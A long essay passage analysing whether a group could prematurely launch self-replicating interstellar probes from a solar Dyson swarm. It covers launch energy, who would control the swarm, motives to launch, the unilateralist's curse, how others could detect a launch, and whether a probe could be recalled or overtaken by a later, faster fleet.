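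The mass of the replicator matters just as much. If replicators weigh 30 grams, almost anyone in a solar-system civilisation could launch one. If they weigh 500 tons, only someone with at least a millionth of the swarm could do so within a few years. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe*, a project page that extrapolates from computing trends, estimates that a payload with the computing power of a human brain would still weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. That would rule out small groups. But a replicator might not need a computer that powerful during the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain amount to 100 terabytes, which DNA could store in about a millionth of a gram, and the replicator could build a computer to run them after it landed. Nobody knows how capable it would have to be before then.

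A launch needs more than energy. A group with a billionth of the swarm would have to store two hours of output and release it in the roughly three minutes the probe spends inside the coilgun. It would also have to own the coilgun, which would be 14 million kilometres long, or 36 times the distance to the Moon.

Slower launches take far less energy. At 1 per cent of light speed, a 500-ton replicator would weigh about 640 tons with its fission brakes, and launching it would take less energy than the world now uses in four days. It would need more than four centuries to reach even the nearest star, but it could then build a swarm there and launch faster probes. The world already produces enough energy for such a launch, but the machines don't exist yet.

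### Who would control the swarm

Someone has to build a Dyson swarm before anyone can use even a billionth of it, and the builder may not want to share. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks control of the long-term future could be settled in any of three stages. On Earth, one actor might win by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one actor might win at the next stage by controlling a Dyson swarm around the Sun. If nobody wins there either, control goes to whoever reaches other stars first. Stone guesses that about 70 per cent of the outcome depends on the contest on Earth, about 30 per cent on the contest for the Sun, and almost nothing on the race to the stars.

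Stone thinks the galaxy matters so little because anyone who wants it should take the Sun first. If one actor sent a spacecraft straight to Alpha Centauri while a rival built collectors around the Sun, the spacecraft would need either a very costly rocket or a laser to push it. The rival would soon be strong enough to interfere with the laser, and could later launch thousands of faster probes. He concludes that the direct route is slower, costs more to start and is easier to disrupt.

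Stone's argument that one actor might win the Sun depends on collectors powering the construction of more collectors, using material mined from asteroids instead of from a dismantled Mercury. In his model, the area of a builder's collectors grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. A rival who starts four years late would therefore need 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up. If the leader spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, and Stone doubts that anyone could manufacture and launch that much equipment in time.

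Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions give a multiplier similar to Stone's. Once their five-year batches of collectors are no longer distinct, the swarm grows about 2.7-fold a year, so a four-year lead gives a factor of about 50 and a five-year lead about 140. But both models depend on machinery that nobody has built.

The dollar figures are much shakier. Stone offers $500 million only as an example, and it looks far too low. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion developing its Starship rocket, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). Lifting Freitas's 443-ton seed factory to low Earth orbit would cost $1.2 billion, not counting its design, at the $2,700 per kilogram that The Space Review's *Beyond launch* gives as SpaceX's cost. A large state could afford the $40 billion, but a longer delay of eight years at the same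 growth rate would multiply the rival's bill by 6,400, to about $3 trillion.

Stone also doubts that several owners could share the Sun peacefully. Collectors closer to the Sun would shade those farther out, so each owner would have a reason to move inwards until its equipment could no longer shed the heat. An actor with much more energy than the others could attack their collectors with lasers or projectiles. He adds that a builder might hide the early stages, since they would look much like asteroid mining.

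His critics have raised three main objections. One is that rivals would start at the same time. A country that could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and every country with that technology would be growing as fast as it could. On this view, a one-year lead would be decisive, so nobody would let a rival get that far ahead. Stone replies that a power trailing on Earth might put all its resources into space while the leaders competed with one another, or that an asteroid-mining company might already have its machines in place.

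The critic who raised this objection also thinks growth could be much faster than Stone assumes. At one doubling a month, a colony of a million tonnes could reach the mass of Mercury in about four years. But faster growth also makes short delays matter more. At that rate the 80-fold gap would open in a little over six months, so rivals who started half a year apart would no longer count as having started together. Rivals with the same technology might easily start that far apart if one already had a mine in space and the others had to launch theirs.

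Another critic thinks the contest may be over before it reaches space, because Earth has so much room for economic growth that a country with a lead might outgrow everyone else without leaving the planet. Stone accepts that the mechanism is much the same in both places. He is not convinced that the contest on Earth matters more, but he is open to the possibility that the contest for the Sun matters very little. He also concedes that he would worry about a superintelligence on Earth even if he controlled the swarm. If the critic is right, whoever wins on Earth also gets the swarm, which would settle who could launch long before anyone builds a probe.

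The third objection is that the technology does not exist. This critic likens the gap between today's papers on mining asteroids or beaming power through space and an autonomous factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern gigafactory. A research programme larger than Apollo might close the gap quickly, but nobody could keep one secret. The objection counts heavily against the idea that a modest company could start the process with $500 million. It doesn't refute Stone's model, which describes what happens once the machines work.

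### What exists in late 2026

The rockets are closest to being ready. Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, made its first orbital flight on 28 September 2026. It completed nearly two orbits and released working communications satellites, although one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). SpaceX flew it again in November on a 22-hour test (*SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*) and called off a plan to catch the returning booster.

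SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service, according to Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson in a podcast that Forethought (2026) released in November. They consider whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break nuclear deterrence from space but not to use it. He and Davidson also discuss the advantages of industrialising the solar system first, such as access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure, and material that does not have to be lifted from Earth.

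Companies also have a commercial reason to put solar panels in space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* examines plans by several large technology companies to run AI data centres in orbit. The companies mainly argue that energy would be cheaper there, because panels in the right orbits receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. Such projects would give them practice at making and operating solar collectors in bulk, which a swarm would also require.

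The Space Review reports that launch costs fell by 95 per cent over three decades while in-space propulsion lagged behind. Even launch technology is far from what a probe would need. An object in low Earth orbit moves at about 8 kilometres a second, and a fission probe at half the speed of light would carry about 450 million times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. To slow down, the probe would need an engine with an exhaust speed of about 4 per cent of light speed, and no engine flown so far has come anywhere near that.

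Self-replicating machinery is just as far off. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) calls the von Neumann probe "far beyond our capabilities" and points out that even the simplest bacterium can grow, which no mechanical tool can do. Ellery is more hopeful, arguing that modern methods could merge or remove several of the thirteen kinds of equipment in Freitas's factory. A 3D printer can do some of the work of both a fabrication shop and an assembly line, and making parts only when they are needed would eliminate the warehouse. Ellery also cites a 2002 experiment that demonstrated some aspects of self-assembly for a lunar rover, but calls it modest. Needing fewer kinds of equipment would help, but the factory would still have to make all of them to copy itself.

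How long the rest will take depends largely on AI. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted a timeline of a few millennia, but Stone thinks someone could begin building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI can do most of the work. He thinks finishing it would take between 20 and 60 years. When critics pressed him on this range, he called it his subjective opinion, informed by an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

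Advanced AI could shorten the path by doing the design work, which would otherwise take a very large number of engineers, and by running the robots that make each generation of collectors. Stone thinks advanced robots might turn rock into working collectors in days or weeks instead of five years, unless a shortage of some material slows production, such as argon for the thrusters or an ingredient of the onboard computers.

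The size of the first factory would then matter little. Launching the million-tonne colony that Stone's critic starts from would cost $2.7 trillion at The Space Review's price. Starting from Freitas's 443 tons instead would add only 11 doublings, or 11 months at one doubling a month. AI cannot remove the need to build one small factory that works in a vacuum, using whatever rock it lands on, and no one has a good basis for predicting when that might be possible.

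### Five reasons to launch

Armstrong and Sandberg object to a common explanation for the absence of aliens, that advanced civilisations don't want to expand. They argue that it assumes a "uniformity of motive", because everyone able to expand, and everyone able to stop others from expanding, would have to share the same reluctance. They describe five motives that could lead somebody to launch.

Some groups would want to settle the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg mention total utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, as well as space enthusiasts and certain religious groups. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, each of these groups gets closer to being able to launch alone. Armstrong and Sandberg also expect them to be among the keenest to claim nearby stars and other sources of energy, which would give them the means to launch sooner.

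Other groups, such as an oppressed minority or a gang of criminals, might launch to escape whoever was in charge, and a few probes would be enough. If they left fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe, the authorities might discover their direction too late to catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is more plausible for a civilisation that already occupies several star systems. They do not expect escapees to take over much of the universe.

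The people in charge might therefore launch first. To stop anyone from escaping or settling elsewhere, they could station police probes in most of the galaxies within reach, even if they had no other use for those galaxies. A whole civilisation might also spread out for safety. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy one that lived around a few stars, and a war could destroy one that lived in a single galaxy.

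The last motive is fear that someone else will launch first. Several civilisations might all be content to leave the universe empty, but each might worry that another will take it and use the resources against them, and know that the others have the same worry. Launching takes few resources, and a defensive launch looks exactly like an aggressive one to everyone else, so Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that none of them has a good reason to wait.

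This reasoning applies equally to rival powers within one solar system, where a race would directly threaten collective reflection. Designing a fast probe is probably easier than working out what the universe should be for. If so, rivals in a race would launch as soon as their probes were ready, with whatever values they held at the time. They would also have used most of their computing power on the race and little on the question of values.

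But the case for rushing is weaker than it looks. A power with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to think before launching. There are so many galaxies that a late launcher might still reach some of them first. Rivals who understood that they were trapped in a race could also agree in advance to divide the galaxies, which would remove most of the reason to hurry if each could check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

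A launch made for any of the five motives could affect which values prevail, even if the motive has nothing to do with values. A post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) points out that a probe's computers would already have to hold vast stores of technical and astronomical information. Specifying the probe's ultimate goal would add perhaps one part in a billion to that information. The instructions could state the goal or tell the probe to obey later orders from home. So people fleeing for their lives could also send their religion to another galaxy with almost no extra data, and a police force could do the same with its politics.

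### When many groups could each act alone

These motives all involve groups that want different things, but a premature launch could also happen if every group wanted the same thing and acted in good faith. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and must judge whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

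Suppose that 100 groups could launch and each has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one launches is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

With 10 such groups it would be about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be almost certain.

Even a careful group could have this 1 per cent chance of launching. Suppose that launching now would be a mistake, and that each group estimates its value with some random error. If the true value is 2.33 standard deviations below zero, a careful group will wrongly conclude that it should launch about once in 100 times. To bring the combined risk from 100 such groups down to 1 per cent, each would have to cut its own chance to about 0.01 per cent, which in this example means launching only if its estimate is at least 1.4 standard deviations above zero. A group that knew it was one of many should therefore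 hold back even when its own best judgement favoured a launch. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue for a similar principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the others think.

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many groups there would be or how tempted they would feel. The result also depends heavily on the groups deciding independently. If the 100 groups formed five blocs, each acting as one, the chance of a launch would fall to about 5 per cent. The chance rises over time, however. If ten independent groups each had a 1 per cent chance of launching in any given year, the chance of a launch within seven years would be even, and a long reflection would last for centuries.

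The number of groups able to launch depends on who controls the swarm. If one actor won control of the Sun, as Stone fears, only that group could launch, but nobody could check its judgement, and its values might prevail whether or not it launched early. If instead ten billion people had equal shares and replicators weighed 30 grams, each person could collect the energy for a probe in less than a day. If one person in a billion strongly wished to launch, about ten people would try. The need for a launcher might stop them, because a gun millions of kilometres long would be much harder to get than a day's worth of sunlight.

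## Whether a launch could be noticed and called back

A gun millions of kilometres long would also be hard to hide. To stop or undo a premature launch, other people would first have to find out about it. They might do so while the group gathers machinery and energy, while the probe accelerates, or after it has left.

### Before the launch

Hiding is easiest at the beginning. Stone imagines a swarm builder posing as an asteroid miner. The swarm's collectors would be only millimetres thick, so telescopes on Earth would hardly see one kept edge-on to Earth. The builder could also work on asteroids on the far side of the Sun, or explain any visible panels as the mine's power supply. Stone gives this about a 20 per cent chance of working, and only for a short time.

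Nobody has an inventory of the solar system that would reveal such a mine. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) counts only a handful of searches for artificial objects there, and treats ruling out structures larger than 10 metres on solid bodies as an unmet goal. Even for the Earth, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite estimates of incoming matter that range from 5 to 300 tons a day. Both works are about finding alien machines, but a human machine on an asteroid would be just as hard to spot.

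If replicators weigh 30 grams, a group might not need a mining company as cover. It could slip a replicator into somebody else's cargo and let it grow on an asteroid. Two unapproved payloads have already flown, both harmless.

In January 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny communications satellites, called SpaceBEEs, into orbit on an Indian rocket. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had rejected its application weeks earlier, and Fortune (2018) described Swarm as the first company to launch satellites without any government regulator's authorisation. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* reports that each satellite was a quarter of the size of a standard one-unit cubesat. According to Gizmodo, the FCC had worried that the US network for tracking objects in orbit could not routinely detect anything so small.

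The FCC learned of the launch only in March, after it had granted Swarm another approval, which it then set aside (In Compliance Magazine). Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC found out (FCC, 2018). The investigation also uncovered unauthorised radio tests with weather balloons. Swarm paid $900,000, but FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that this was enough to deter others (Via Satellite, 2019). The FCC also issued an advisory reminding the industry that its licensing rules are mandatory.

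The other case became known only because the person responsible talked about it. Beresheet, a lunar lander built by the Israeli organisation SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon in April 2019 carrying an archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. In August the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also held thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years in a dormant state. He had added them late without telling SpaceIL, so it could not have declared them to anyone who reviewed the flight.

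Both rockets launched openly. Swarm's satellites went up after a regulator had refused them, and the tardigrades travelled inside Beresheet's archive, which everyone had agreed to carry. States are legally responsible for what their companies do in space, but a review of declared cargo cannot detect undeclared items. A 30-gram replicator would fit easily inside a similar archive.

The replicator would become harder to hide as it built collectors, because they have to shed heat. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) puts a complete Dyson swarm at 200 to 400 kelvin, brightest at infrared wavelengths of about 10 to 20 microns. From another star, the swarm would look much like the dust around young stars and red giants, but people in the same solar system would soon tell the difference. Even a billionth of a swarm would have about 42 million square kilometres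 of collectors, nearly the area of Asia, and would give off roughly twice as much heat as the Earth. Turning the collectors edge-on to one planet would not hide them from telescopes elsewhere.

The length of the warning depends on how fast the swarm grows. At the rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, about 2.7-fold a year, the collectors would cover an area the size of Switzerland seven years before they reached a billionth of a complete swarm. If the swarm doubled every month, the warning would be ten months.

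Monitors would do better to watch for launchers than for collectors, because seeing the collectors would not reveal what they were for. In a civilisation that already ran its industry on a swarm of collectors, someone could use a billionth of the power to launch a probe with a light replicator without attracting attention.

### The launch itself

A coilgun would be conspicuous when it fired as well as during construction. At the assumed efficiency of 50 per cent, launching a 35-tonne fission probe would waste about 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules, as much energy as the probe received. If the gun shed this heat in the three minutes the probe spends in the barrel, it would radiate about 15 times the power of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If it stored the heat and released it over a year, it would radiate about 15 terawatts, still equivalent to most of the power humanity uses today.

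A rocket would be harder to hide than the gun. To leave at half the speed of light and still have fuel to stop, a fission rocket would need a mass of about 36 million tonnes, and burning the launch fuel would release about 5,000 times as much energy as the gun wastes.

A launch powered by a beam would probably be the hardest to notice. *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2015) models a microwave array on Earth that pushes a one-tonne craft towards Mars by reflecting radiation off its sail. The array needs 1.5 terawatts, and about 10 per cent of the beam misses the sail. Someone directly in line with the beam 326 light years away would receive radio bursts lasting tens of seconds, but the beam covers only about a trillionth of the sky.

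Lasers would give a similar result. Guillochon and Loeb (2026), in *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails*, consider an array 10 to 40 kilometres wide, divided into 40-metre tiles that have to emit in step. If each tile is typically off by a tenth of a wavelength, about 5 per cent of the light, or 80 gigawatts, misses the sail. The Roman Space Telescope, which NASA launched in August 2026, could see the resulting half-minute flash from anywhere in the Galaxy if the beam crossed the telescope. A randomly placed observer as far away as the Galaxy's centre has about one chance in 770 billion of being in the strip swept out by the detectable part of one launch.

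A careful group could leak even less light. Vidal and colleagues point out that a beam perfectly matched to its sail would leave nothing to detect. Guillochon and Loeb calculate that keeping the tiles in step to within a ninetieth of a wavelength, as laboratory experiments have done, would cut the stray light to about 0.08 per cent.

The sail also reflects nearly all the light. If that light returned to the array, it would be about 400 times as intense as the array's own output, so the sail has to deflect it. The deflected beam would sweep across far more of the sky than the leak, though only for a couple of seconds at any one place. Even this beam would no longer be visible if the group aimed it at a collector to recover the power.

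By these calculations, distant strangers would almost certainly miss a launch. A group would find it harder to hide from rivals in its own solar system, who could see the array and its waste heat from far outside the beam. At the 1 g acceleration used in these designs, a 35-tonne probe would need nearly seven months and more than 50 terawatts to reach half the speed of light. Faster acceleration would shorten the launch but require proportionally more power. As Stone pointed out about laser launches to Alpha Centauri, a rival who noticed in time could interfere with the beam.

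### In flight

Once the launcher is off, the probe coasts with its engine shut down and is nearly invisible, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg chose a cross-section of only one square centimetre to deal with dust. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 0.14 watts of sunlight would fall on it. From a similar distance, a dark object of that size would be tens of thousands of times too faint for the deepest exposures astronomers have made. A 50-metre needle seen from the side would reflect a few thousand times more light and still be too faint. Those exposures also take many hours, and a probe at half the speed of light covers the distance from the Sun to the Earth in 17 minutes.

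The probe might be easier to see by its own heat. Wright (2021) reports in *SETI in 2020* that Hoang and Loeb concluded that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect objects moving through the solar system at mildly relativistic speeds. But the telescope's field of view is much smaller than the full Moon, and a probe at half the speed of light would pass Neptune's orbit in a little over eight hours, so somebody would have to know where to point the telescope.

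Gas would also warm the probe. Osmanov (2019) argues in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* that tiny self-copying robots could glow in the infrared as they hit interstellar protons, and that their luminosity might become enormous. A probe that does not copy itself on the way would be much dimmer. If interstellar space holds about one atom per cubic centimetre, each square centimetre of the probe's leading surface would absorb about 0.4 watts at half the speed of light.

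At 99 per cent of light speed, the probe's glow would be about 190 watts. But because the probe would be moving directly away from observers at home, they would see the glow stretched to 14 times its original wavelength and about 40,000 times dimmer than the same glow from a probe at rest. Between galaxies, the gas is about a million times thinner, so the glow would almost vanish.

The faint microwave radiation that fills the universe would also bounce off the probe. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculated that an observer near the path of a very fast craft would see the apparent temperature of the reflected radiation drop sharply, and its brightness rise, as the craft passed. They know of no natural source that behaves this way, but they leave open how far away current instruments could detect it. The pattern is clear at 95 per cent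 of light speed and much weaker at 64 per cent. A probe this small would be hopeless to detect this way, because it would scatter less than a millionth of a watt even at 99 per cent. People at home would see the probe from behind, where the reflected radiation is colder than the background.

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that settling the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. The probes would brake only briefly, so an observer would be lucky to be looking at the time. Inside a new galaxy, the replicators could surround a single star with collectors, or put smaller collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, and use that power to send slower probes to all the other stars. This argument applies to observers in other galaxies, because Armstrong and Sandberg are explaining why we might not have noticed aliens. It wouldn't help a group hide the start of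 the project from its neighbours, who can see the collectors and the launcher. If the neighbours miss those, they will probably never find the probe by looking for it.

### Calling it back

Suppose that the neighbours do notice, or that the group changes its mind. They could send a radio signal or a faster craft after the probe. If the probe travels at a speed $v$ and the pursuer leaves $L$ years later at a speed $u$, both as fractions of the speed of light, the probe starts $vL$ light years ahead. The gap shrinks by $u-v$ light years a year, so the pursuer needs

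$$t=\frac{vL}{u-v}\ \text{years}.$$

Ten years after launch, a probe travelling at half the speed of light is five light years away. A pursuer sent then at 99 per cent of the speed of light gains 0.49 light years each year and catches it in about 10 years. If the probe itself travels at 99 per cent, a radio command sent one year after launch gains 0.01 light years each year and takes 99 years to reach it. A reply would take another 99 years, so the sender would wait nearly two centuries to learn whether the command had worked. The times in the table grow in proportion to the delay between the probe's launch and the sending of the pursuer or signal.

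| Probe's speed | Radio signal sent one year later | Pursuer at 99% sent one year later | Wait for a reply to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |
| 80% | 4 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 99% | 99 years | never | 198 years |

A recall is much simpler if the command arrives before the probe does, because after landing the probe starts to copy itself and the command has to reach every copy. For a target $d$ light years away and a probe travelling at a fraction $v$ of light speed, the signal has to leave within $d(1/v-1)$ years of the launch. At 99 per cent of light speed, that is only 16 days for a probe sent to Alpha Centauri and about 25,000 years for one sent to the Andromeda galaxy. Intergalactic launches, which have the largest consequences, therefore leave the most time to send a recall.

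Because the universe is expanding, a signal sent too late can never catch a probe bound for the farthest galaxies. With Armstrong and Sandberg's cosmological figures, a signal sent now could cover about 15.5 billion comoving light years, slightly less than Ord's estimate, and a probe at 99 per cent of light speed could cover 13.3 billion. A signal loses about one light year of range for every year it is delayed, so it must leave within about 2.3 billion years of the probe. A craft with the same top speed as the probe can't catch it, however short the delay. The expansion slows the earlier probe slightly more, but at 99 per cent of light speed this closes only about a seventh of the gap.

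Armstrong and Sandberg's fugitives therefore flee too fast for other craft to catch, but signals could still reach them. At 99 per cent of light speed, where $\gamma$ is about 7, a signal sent up to 2.3 billion years after launch would eventually arrive. That limit is roughly 16 billion years divided by $\gamma$, so the fugitives could shorten it by travelling faster. Yurtsever and Wilkinson find that when $\gamma$ reaches about 100 million, drag from the microwave background becomes a serious obstacle and its photons begin to create electrons and positrons in the hull. Even at that speed, a signal sent up to about 160 years after launch would eventually reach the probe.

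All of this assumes that the probe can receive commands. Its makers could leave out the receiver, and fugitives or people certain of their values would have good reason to. Even a group that wanted to keep its options open might hesitate to include one, because anyone who stole the codes could also command the probe. Makers who include a receiver must decide when it will operate. In MacAskill's version of the scenario, the radio telescopes would be built after arrival, so an order to stop could take effect only then. A cautious design would keep the replicator dormant until it received permission to start, so a lost signal would do no harm, but only a group that already accepted the need to wait would build it that way.

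The sender also has to aim the signal. Suppose someone used the 10-kilometre laser array from Guillochon and Loeb's design as a transmitter, at its full 1.5 terawatts. When the signal caught the probe 99 light years away, the beam would be about 240,000 kilometres wide, and the probe's square centimetre would receive roughly a billion photons a second. That is more than enough for a message if the sender knows the probe's path to within 120,000 kilometres, as the people who launched it might. Neighbours who knew the launch direction only to within half a degree would have to spread the same light over the cone of possible paths, and the probe would receive about one photon every six weeks.

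If the probe isn't listening, someone would have to destroy or capture it. The pursuer in the example would approach the slower probe at 97 per cent of the speed of light, as measured from the probe. To capture it, the pursuer would first have to brake, which with the antimatter engine would require a starting mass about 40 times its final mass. Destroying the probe would take much less mass, because at that speed a grain of about three billionths of a gram carries as much energy as the grenade that Armstrong and Sandberg use as the limit of what a probe could survive. The grain would have to hit a target of one square centimetre, so the pursuer would need to release a cloud with one grain per square centimetre, wide enough to cover everywhere the probe might be. If the pursuer knew the probe's position to within 1,000 kilometres, the cloud would weigh about 90 tonnes. If the position was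 uncertain by 120,000 kilometres, it would weigh more than a million tonnes. Larger or better-shielded probes would need heavier grains.

That is what it takes to stop one probe. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter fleet has 165 billion of them, all launched at 99 per cent of light speed, so a pursuer with the same top speed would never catch any.

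## Whether a later launch could overtake or displace the first

People who want to keep the first group from taking the universe could fly faster and reach the galaxies first, or drive the group out after it has landed. Neither approach requires catching the first group's probes.

### How much of a head start is enough

Suppose the first probe travels at a speed $v_1$ and the later one at $v_2$, both as fractions of the speed of light, to a destination $D$ light years away. The trips take $D/v_1$ and $D/v_2$ years, so the later probe arrives first if it leaves within

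$$D\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right)$$

years of the first. The table gives this longest permissible delay for three pairs of speeds. As before, these are theoretical estimates for machines that do not exist.

| Destination | Distance (light years) | 99% of light speed against 50% | 99% against 80% | 99.9% against 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 4.2 years | 1 year | 14 days |
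| Far outskirts of the Milky Way | 100,000 | 99,000 years | 24,000 years | 900 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 600,000 years | 23,000 years |
| A galaxy a billion light years away | 1 billion | 990 million years | 240 million years | 9 million years |

Unless the first probe is very slow, whoever launches it gets the nearby stars, because hardly anyone else could respond within 14 days, or even within a year. A probe that left for the nearest star at 1 per cent of light speed would arrive after any probe launched at 99 per cent in the following four centuries.

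The table ignores the expansion of the universe. Expansion helps the faster probe, because a slower one loses a larger share of its speed as it coasts. With Armstrong and Sandberg's cosmological figures, expansion lengthens the last delay in the table from 9.1 million to about 9.8 million years.

At greater distances, the slower probe never arrives. By the galaxy counts given earlier, a fleet at half the speed of light can reach less than 3 per cent of the galaxies that a fleet at 99 per cent can reach, and a fleet at 80 per cent can reach about 18 per cent of them. On the same cosmological figures, a probe at 99.9 per cent could reach out to about 14.8 billion light years, which would give it roughly a third more galaxies than a 99 per cent probe. A rival with such probes could wait a billion years and still reach some galaxies that the first group never could.

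The rule also shows how much the first group keeps. Suppose it launches at half the speed of light, and the rest of humanity deliberates for 10,000 years, as MacAskill suggests, before launching at 99 per cent. The first group gets only the stars within about 10,000 light years, a small part of the Milky Way. If the speeds are instead 99 and 99.9 per cent, it gets everything within 1.1 million light years, which includes the whole Milky Way but not Andromeda. With the same speeds and a million years of deliberation, that distance grows to 110 million light years, which contains about two thousand bright galaxies out of more than four billion.

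An early launch does the most damage when its probes can already travel about as fast as any probes ever will, because no later fleet could overtake them.

### Waiting for a faster ship

Settlers may also arrive to find somebody already there. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew takes 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and finds it full of people who left later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap because everyone may keep putting off the journey if they expect faster ships.

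The way out is the "wait calculation". If the speed of the best ship doubles every $h$ years, and the trip would take $\tau_0$ years with today's ship, then someone who leaves after $t$ years arrives after

$$T(t)=t+\tau_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

years. Waiting pays as long as another year of progress cuts the trip by more than a year. The balance tips when the trip has shrunk to $h/\ln 2$ years, and a ship that leaves then arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later.

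Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as saying it is best to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) gives Kennedy's total as 712 years. The totals differ, but both imply a wait of centuries.

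Heller thinks progress has been much faster than that. From an 1804 steam locomotive that moved at about one metre a second to the Voyager 1 spacecraft at 17 kilometres a second, top speeds grew by 4.72 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, delaying the launch isn't worthwhile if the trip would already take less than about 22 years. If the trip would take 100 years today, a probe would arrive soonest by launching 33 years from now and travelling for 22 years.

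Speeds cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller also modelled growth in the probe's kinetic energy instead of its speed. For Alpha Centauri, waiting for a faster probe no longer brings an earlier arrival once probes can reach 19.6 per cent of the speed of light. This threshold rises with distance, to 50 per cent for a star 13.5 light years away, and approaches the speed of light for distant stars.

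Heller's examples go no farther than 1,000 light years. If the same growth continued, the best time to leave for Andromeda would be when probes could travel at about 99.9998 per cent of light speed and arrive about five years after light would. Improving probes from 20 per cent of light speed to that speed would take a little over a century. So a group that launched at 20 per cent would arrive about ten million years after a group that waited.

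But exponential growth cannot be relied on to continue for that long. Heller does not claim it will, and warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically change the results. Braking is also a problem, because with the antimatter engine described earlier, stopping a 30-gram replicator from that speed would take a probe of more than five tonnes.

Even if the calculation is right, it gives a group only a weak reason to delay its launch. A group that cares about distant galaxies would gain by waiting decades or centuries for better engines, but the long reflection would take much longer than that. The calculation also assumes that each traveller makes the trip once. A group that could spare the energy for one probe could launch a slow one now and a fast one later, so it would lose little by starting early.

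Kennedy also argues against waiting too long, because leaving earlier may prove better if growth slows, and a technological leap large enough to justify the delay is unlikely. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013) adds that competition between missions is inevitable and that no international law will operate in interstellar space, so voyagers could escape predators, on the way or at the destination, only by timing their departure precisely. This advice is useful to settlers but makes matters worse for everyone else, because a group that followed it would keep its launch date secret.

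### What the extra speed costs

A faster probe needs more fuel to stop. With the antimatter engine, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator must weigh 3.2 kilograms to stop from 99 per cent of light speed and 24 kilograms to stop from 99.9 per cent. Each kilogram of the heavier probe also needs about three and a half times as much kinetic energy at launch. At the usual 50 per cent efficiency, launching the 24-kilogram probe would take as much energy as the world now uses in two months, and launching the 3.2-kilogram probe would take about two days' worth. Even the larger amount is very little for a civilisation with a swarm.

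The launcher is a bigger obstacle. At the acceleration assumed earlier, a coilgun would have to be about two billion kilometres long, longer than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Unless the probes could withstand higher accelerations, the builders would probably have to use beams instead.

Dust also does more damage at higher speed. At 99.9 per cent of light speed, a grain of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ kilograms hits with the energy of a grenade. That is less than a third of the mass needed at 99 per cent, and under Armstrong and Sandberg's rule for grain sizes, nearly three times as many grains are at least that heavy. For the farthest galaxies that a 99 per cent probe can reach, the average number of fatal collisions per probe rises from 3.4 to 9.7, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive rises from about 30 to about 17,000. If the dust thins out as the universe expands, about 40 would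 be enough.

These estimates are for the longest trips. Two probes would be enough to reach a galaxy a billion light years away at either speed. A later fleet could therefore overtake the first at moderate distances with few extra resources, and would need many more only near the edge of the reachable universe.

### A galaxy is a large target

A later launch could still take much of a galaxy where another group's probes landed first. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a replicator's copies need tens of thousands of years to spread from where it lands to the other side. Suppose a rival's probes arrive 10,000 years after the first group's, having flown at the same speed. By then the first group's copies can have travelled at most 10,000 light years from the landing point, which is about 4 per cent of the area of the disc. If the rival had aimed its probes at many different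 parts of the galaxy, it could take most of the rest.

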